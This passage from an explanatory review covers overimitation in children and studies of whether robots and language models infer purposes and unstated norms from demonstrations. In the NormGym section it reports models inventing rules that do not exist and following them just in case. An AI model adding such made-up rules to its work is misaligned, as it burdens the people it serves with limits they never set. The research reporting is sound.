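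In another experiment, old agents died and new ones replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the agents eventually forgot the duties even when they lived for 600. Each duty belonged to one role, so a newcomer might have only one other agent to learn it from. A duty to tap boxes would be easier to pass on if everyone had it and boxes were common.

Agents that began without any rules also came to share some, many of them useless. This resembles overimitation but may happen for a different reason. The designers penalized agents for breaking a rule they believed in, so a useless rule could survive once enough agents believed in it.

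### What the learner would need to see

Children seem to use several kinds of evidence that a record of positions and movements would leave out.

| Cue children seem to use | What a machine would need to observe | How it could use the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Visible constraint | The blanket or locked door, and which actions it rules out for the demonstrator and for the machine | Explain the odd method without adding a reward or rule |
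| Mark of accident | Words such as "Whoops!", her expression, and whether she corrects herself | Treat the action as a slip, even if it happens more than once |
| Ostensive cue | Whom she looks at or names, and before which step | Decide whether she is teaching or just doing the task |
| Several people acting alike | Who they are, whether they act independently and what they know about the object | Give more weight to a shared rule than to personal taste |
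| Later efficient demonstration | The same kind of box in the same state, opened without the tap, and who opened it | Conclude that the tap is unnecessary for opening the box |
| Protest at omission | Who left out the step, what activity they had announced and who objected | Infer that a rule exists and whom it applies to |

A later efficient demonstration is the easiest of these for a simple learner to use. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats first get food after a light and a tone together, and then after the light alone. They later respond less to the tone, as if they had worked out that the light had been enough all along. A robot could discount the tap in the same way after seeing a box open without it. But it would learn only that the tap isn't needed to open the box. Tapping may still be the custom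 if the person who skipped it was in a hurry or didn't know to do it.

Protest needs more interpretation because the complaint may be about a rule or only about a word, as with the puppet that said it would dax. A robot that treated every complaint as proof of a rule would infer too many rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include punishment or approval in their experiments, but they point out that both could be evidence of a norm as well as a reason to follow it.

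### Where machines differ from children

Even with these cues, a robot would have to allow for larger differences between its body and the demonstrator's than a child does. An infant who sees a woman press a lamp with her head has a head and hands that work in much the same way, so what is awkward for her is probably awkward for the infant. A robot with one arm and a camera on top may have no obvious equivalent of a forehead, and if its only gripper is holding a tray, pressing the lamp with its elbow may be sensible. It has to judge the efficiency of the woman's action by what her body can do, and then plan its own action around a different body. Taylor-Davies and colleagues make a similar point about people, noting that someone who can't swim can get into trouble by copying someone who is able to cross deep water.

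Children also share many of the demonstrator's interests and grow up among people who do things her way. Before the experiment starts, they already know roughly why people open boxes. A robot may have to learn this from the same recordings it uses to interpret the tap.

The biggest difference between children and imitation-learning algorithms may be that children can want to belong. If a child taps the box because she enjoys being like the adult, tapping achieves something for her even though it does nothing to the box. Her behaviour doesn't show that tapping would help a machine learn about boxes. An engineer who made a robot copy as many useless steps as a four-year-old does would reproduce the effects of the child's motives without knowing whether those effects are useful to the robot.

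But a machine can follow a custom without wanting to belong. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that designers can often simply give machines the goal of complying with norms. A robot could then tap around people who expect it and skip the tap elsewhere. It would still have to know who expects the tap, and the apple-collecting newcomer shows that an agent with this goal can still follow rules that don't exist.

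### Should a machine copy steps it can't explain?

There is a good case for copying by default. Ho and colleagues mention someone who washes her hands after touching raw chicken. A robot that watched her cook and kept only the steps that visibly changed the meal would leave out the washing. The dinner would look the same, and the robot would learn about its mistake only when someone got ill, if at all. As with the child and the box, copying an unnecessary step does less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

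Copying also tends to keep a machine close to things people have done. A robot that optimises the wrong reward can do something no demonstrator would do, such as tapping a box forever. But copying doesn't guarantee safety, as the network that watched the brake light shows. The robot's own mistakes can take it into situations the demonstrator never faced.

A child who taps a box unnecessarily before opening it wastes a second, but a company whose robots copied the tap on a million boxes would waste about 278 hours. Some steps are also dangerous in a new setting. A tap that does nothing to a wooden box may break a glass one, and a robot shouldn't learn to carry pans bare-handed from a person who did so only because she couldn't find a glove. If robots learn from one another, they may keep repeating a useless step long after the people who started it have stopped.

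Copying seems a reasonable default for easy, harmless steps that the robot can't explain, but not for actions that the demonstrator was visibly forced into or did by accident. The robot doesn't have to keep copying indefinitely, either. It could ask the adult whether it may skip the tap, or skip it once while she watches, though in the raw chicken example it should ask. If it skips the tap and the box stays shut, the tap was probably necessary. If the box opens and she objects, there may be a rule, and if she doesn't seem to mind, the robot has some reason to stop tapping.

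## Can current robots and language models infer purposes and norms from behaviour?

A robot deciding whether to copy a demonstrator's tap needs some idea of what the tap is for. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, doubted that the large language models of the time could infer such purposes. They described these models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that is very good at passing on what people already know. Children do this too, but they also discover new things by acting on the world.

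Part of their evidence came from a test with everyday objects. If you had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, a plant pot would protect your hand, but a coffee lid wouldn't, even though it goes with coffee. Children aged three to seven chose the object that would work 85% of the time, and adults 96%. Language models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing one that would work.

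In another test, a machine lit up only when the right blocks were on it. Four-year-olds found these blocks by trying them, but language models given a description of what the children did and saw struggled to work out the rule.

Yiu and colleagues left open whether large models copy people as children do, for example by leaving out mistakes. Researchers have since tested newer systems on related problems. Robots had to carry out a task in a changed scene, and language models had to learn an unstated rule.

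### When the original object is missing

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested whether robots can reproduce what a person was trying to do rather than just the person's movements. A robot watches a video of someone doing a task, then has to do the task in its own scene, which differs from the video to one of four degrees. The table shows the four degrees for a video of someone steeping a tea bag.

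| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same objects in the same places | The person's movements |
| 1 | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | The same end state, by different movements |
| 2 | Loose tea leaves replace the tea bag | Making tea |
| 3 | There is matcha powder but no tea | The purpose, a hot drink, by mixing instead of steeping |

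Nobody tells the robot which level it faces. Level 3 resembles the problem of the coffee and the plant pot, except that the robot also has to handle the substitute.

The researchers trained nine models on up to 45 tasks, using human videos paired with recordings of a robot doing the same task. They tested all nine in simulation and four of them on a real robot, where people judged the results. Some tests used the training tasks, and others used new tasks, which the models attempted either with no further training or after training on 10 robot demonstrations of each task.

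Zhou and colleagues report that performance was stable up to level 2 and collapsed at level 3. This was true of the real robot, but not of all nine models. In simulation, the models did worst at level 2, partly because that level also made the robot switch arms. The level 3 substitutes were also easier to handle in simulation, where the robot could often use roughly the method it had learned for the original object.

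On the real robot, the average success rate on new tasks after the 10 demonstrations was 42% at levels 0 and 1, 39% at level 2 and 29% at level 3. But one model, XSkill, accounts for most of the drop. The table shows XSkill separately from the other three models, whose averages on familiar tasks are calculated from the published figures.

| Tasks and models | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
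|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| New tasks, other three | 38% | 36% | 33% | 29% |
| Familiar tasks, XSkill | 64% | 69% | 63% | 57% |
| Familiar tasks, other three | 51% | 50% | 51% | 33% |

On new tasks, XSkill's success rate halved at level 3, while the other models' rates barely changed. On familiar tasks, the other models' rates dropped sharply and XSkill's did not. Substitutes therefore seem to lower success rates, but not consistently for any one model.

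It is also unclear how strongly success at level 3 indicates that a model inferred a purpose. Each task had only one substitute, and for every familiar task the models had trained on 50 demonstrations that used it. A robot trained to mix matcha after watching a video of tea could succeed by remembering what to do.

Tests on new tasks without further training avoid this problem. In these tests, the best success rate was 13% in simulation and 29% on the real robot. But the real robot did about as well at level 3 as at level 0. It averaged between 19% and 25% at level 3, depending on the amount of earlier training, and between 18% and 23% at level 0. If inferring the purpose were the main difficulty, you would expect a gap between the two levels, although success rates this low could hide one.

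Many of the failures had nothing to do with inferring purposes, such as grippers closing before they reached the object or dropping it early. One of the four models on the real robot, π0.5, got a detailed written description instead of the video. The description stated the person's goal, so the model didn't need to infer it, yet it succeeded only about 4% of the time on new tasks without further training.

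Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models used the videos at all. In simulation, they kept the robot's scene the same but showed it a video of an unrelated task. One model's success rate on the original task fell from 81% to 30%, and another's from 67% to zero, so both models used the video. The first model still succeeded sometimes, presumably because it recognised the task from the objects in front of it.

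### Inferring a purpose by planning

The models in *The Imitator Game* turn a video or description into movements without needing an explicit statement of the person's goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that infers the goal first. Given one to three demonstrations, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, suggests several explanations. Each is a short program that lists goals, the order of the steps and any constraints, such as placing utensils upright in a pot, from largest to smallest.

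A planner then scores each explanation by how sensible it would make the demonstrations, using the same Bayesian rule as inverse planning. The vision-language model uses the scores to suggest better explanations, and the process repeats. Finally, the planner uses the best explanation to plan movements for a new scene.

Like the adults who watched the dot in the maze, the planner treats a detour as evidence of what the person wanted only if a more direct route was available. It also uses features that would be unlikely if the person hadn't intended them. Suppose only 5% of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright throughout. If the person keeps it upright, an explanation that requires this becomes 20 times as likely relative to one that doesn't, or 8,000 times after three such demonstrations.

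The researchers first tried this on a computer, with 35 tasks that involved moving shapes around a table. Some tasks depended only on position and order, while others had conditions such as "if there is a triangle, move the circles". On the simpler tasks, the system succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, it succeeded 19% and 22% of the time. Extra demonstrations helped much more when the system could check its explanations against them.

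People who watched videos of the demonstrations and described the task in words did better than the system, though they were far from perfect. The system did better after three demonstrations than people did after one. It also matched people when the researchers accepted a correct answer among its five best explanations, but people had only one guess.

Zandonati and colleagues tested four longer sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm. The system found the right explanation for three of the four, even from one demonstration. The versions without the planner's scores found it for none. In new scenes, the full system's plans met the person's goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. These figures leave out physical mistakes such as dropped objects, so the arm itself would have succeeded less often.

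This result partly supports Yiu and colleagues. The vision-language model could suggest plausible purposes, but something else had to test them against what had happened. Because the study included only four tasks, it shows that this approach can work but not how often it would.

### Learning a norm nobody states

Observers can often infer an action's purpose from what it achieves, but following a norm may achieve nothing visible. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms they could not have read about. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, with a task such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine other characters are doing similar things, and a hidden norm applies to everyone.

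The researchers invented 50 such norms. One forbids leaving by the left door, another allows people to move only on even-numbered turns, and a third requires the queue to bend left. Others assign seats by shirt colour. The newcomer can break any of them, but anyone who does gets a red X that everyone can see.

The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm while doing its task, and it writes down its guesses about the norm along the way. The researchers then test it in new situations where the shortest route would break the norm. To succeed, it must finish the task without breaking the norm once.

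| Who played the newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

Four smaller models almost always failed. The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest model, which reached nearly 96% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

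The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks from the human figure, because the researchers counted only the best person's result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would master it about 94% of the time. Li and colleagues used the figure only to show that people can solve the tasks, and it can't show whether a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

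The strongest models' results are still a real change from 2023. These norms can't have been in the training data, yet Claude Opus 5 learned them well enough to succeed more than half the time, and nearly as often in places it had never seen. That is closer to working out how an unfamiliar machine works than to repeating a known fact. But Li and colleagues did not repeat the tests that used blocks or household objects, so their results don't show whether newer models would choose the plant pot.

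### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models learned most about a norm when they broke it themselves. Their written guesses improved less after they saw someone else get a red X, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. People who did the same tasks mostly said they relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that characters had to stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different group. Over the next 56 turns, it saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without getting a red X. It revised its guess only when it got a red X itself. Its memory covered only the last 10 turns, but those would have contained about 30 counterexamples on average.

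This is a clear failure to learn from others, but the overall comparison is less clear. An observer learns very little from most correct moves, because walking to the counter, for example, is consistent with almost any norm. You would therefore expect even a good learner to improve only slightly, on average, after each correct move.

The prompts may also have made the models' own mistakes easier to detect than other characters' mistakes. According to the paper, the picture showed every red X, but the accompanying text mentioned only those that the newcomer received. The newcomer's memory also recorded whether it had received one. Some models might have learned more from other characters' mistakes if the text had described those too.

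Training one small model on related exercises raised its success rate on new norms from zero to at most 14%, but it still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. Children can learn to tap a box by watching one adult do it. If a robot in a home or hospital learns customs mainly from its own mistakes, people there have to put up with each mistake.

The models also inferred norms that didn't exist, as the apple-collecting newcomer did. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. For one queue, it correctly inferred where to stand but added that people had to leave by a certain route and keep out of certain areas.

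Following an extra rule can make sense here, much as a child may tap a box to be safe. The newcomer loses 20 points for breaking a norm and only 0.1 for each turn, so a detour of 10 turns is worth taking if the direct route has more than a 5% chance of breaking a norm. But a model that follows a rule just in case should still describe that rule as doubtful.

### Forced choices and useless steps

None of these studies tests whether a system copies an odd action less when something forced the demonstrator to do it. The Imitator Game changes the robot's scene but not the person's reasons for acting. Researchers could adapt it by filming someone closing a drawer with a hip, once with full hands and once with empty hands. If a robot with a free gripper copied the hip movement equally often after both videos, it would not be taking the constraint into account.

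The planning system should do better when the obstacle is in the scene, such as a locked door, because its planner can detect that the direct route was unavailable. But people gave the demonstrations by controlling the robot's own arm, so they had the same physical limits as the robot. The study therefore can't show how the system would handle a constraint on the demonstrator's body, such as the blanket.

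Its handling of useless steps could also be misleading. It describes a scene mainly by which objects are in, on or held by something, and how they are positioned. A tap on a lid might change none of these, so the system could leave out the tap simply because its description could not represent it. But the system would register someone lifting a spoon out of a pot and putting it back before starting. Because an efficient plan would not include this step, the system could easily treat it as something the person wanted, much as a child might.

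The closest these studies come to an overimitation test is a small experiment in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters a pointless habit, such as pausing after every step. Nobody got a red X for skipping the habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that people were queueing and giving way to each other.

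Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success. That seems right, but success meant finishing the task without breaking the real norm. A model that also copied the useless habit of pausing after every step could still get a full score if it finished in time. The experiment therefore shows that the habit rarely stopped the model from following the norm, but it doesn't show that the model avoided copying the habit.

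A direct test would record whether the system copies a useless step, such as tapping a box before opening it, and then change the reason for copying it. A robot whose only goal is to get the toy should tap an opaque box while it is unsure how the box works, and stop once a clear box reveals that the lid lifts freely. If it also has to respect local customs, it should start tapping again when people object to its skipping the step. A robot that never taps would look efficient with the clear box, but it would fail when the box is opaque or when people object.

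A test of language models would also need unfamiliar objects and actions, because the lamp experiment is well known. A model that has read about it could say that the blanket matters and still fail to recognise a forced choice in any other situation.
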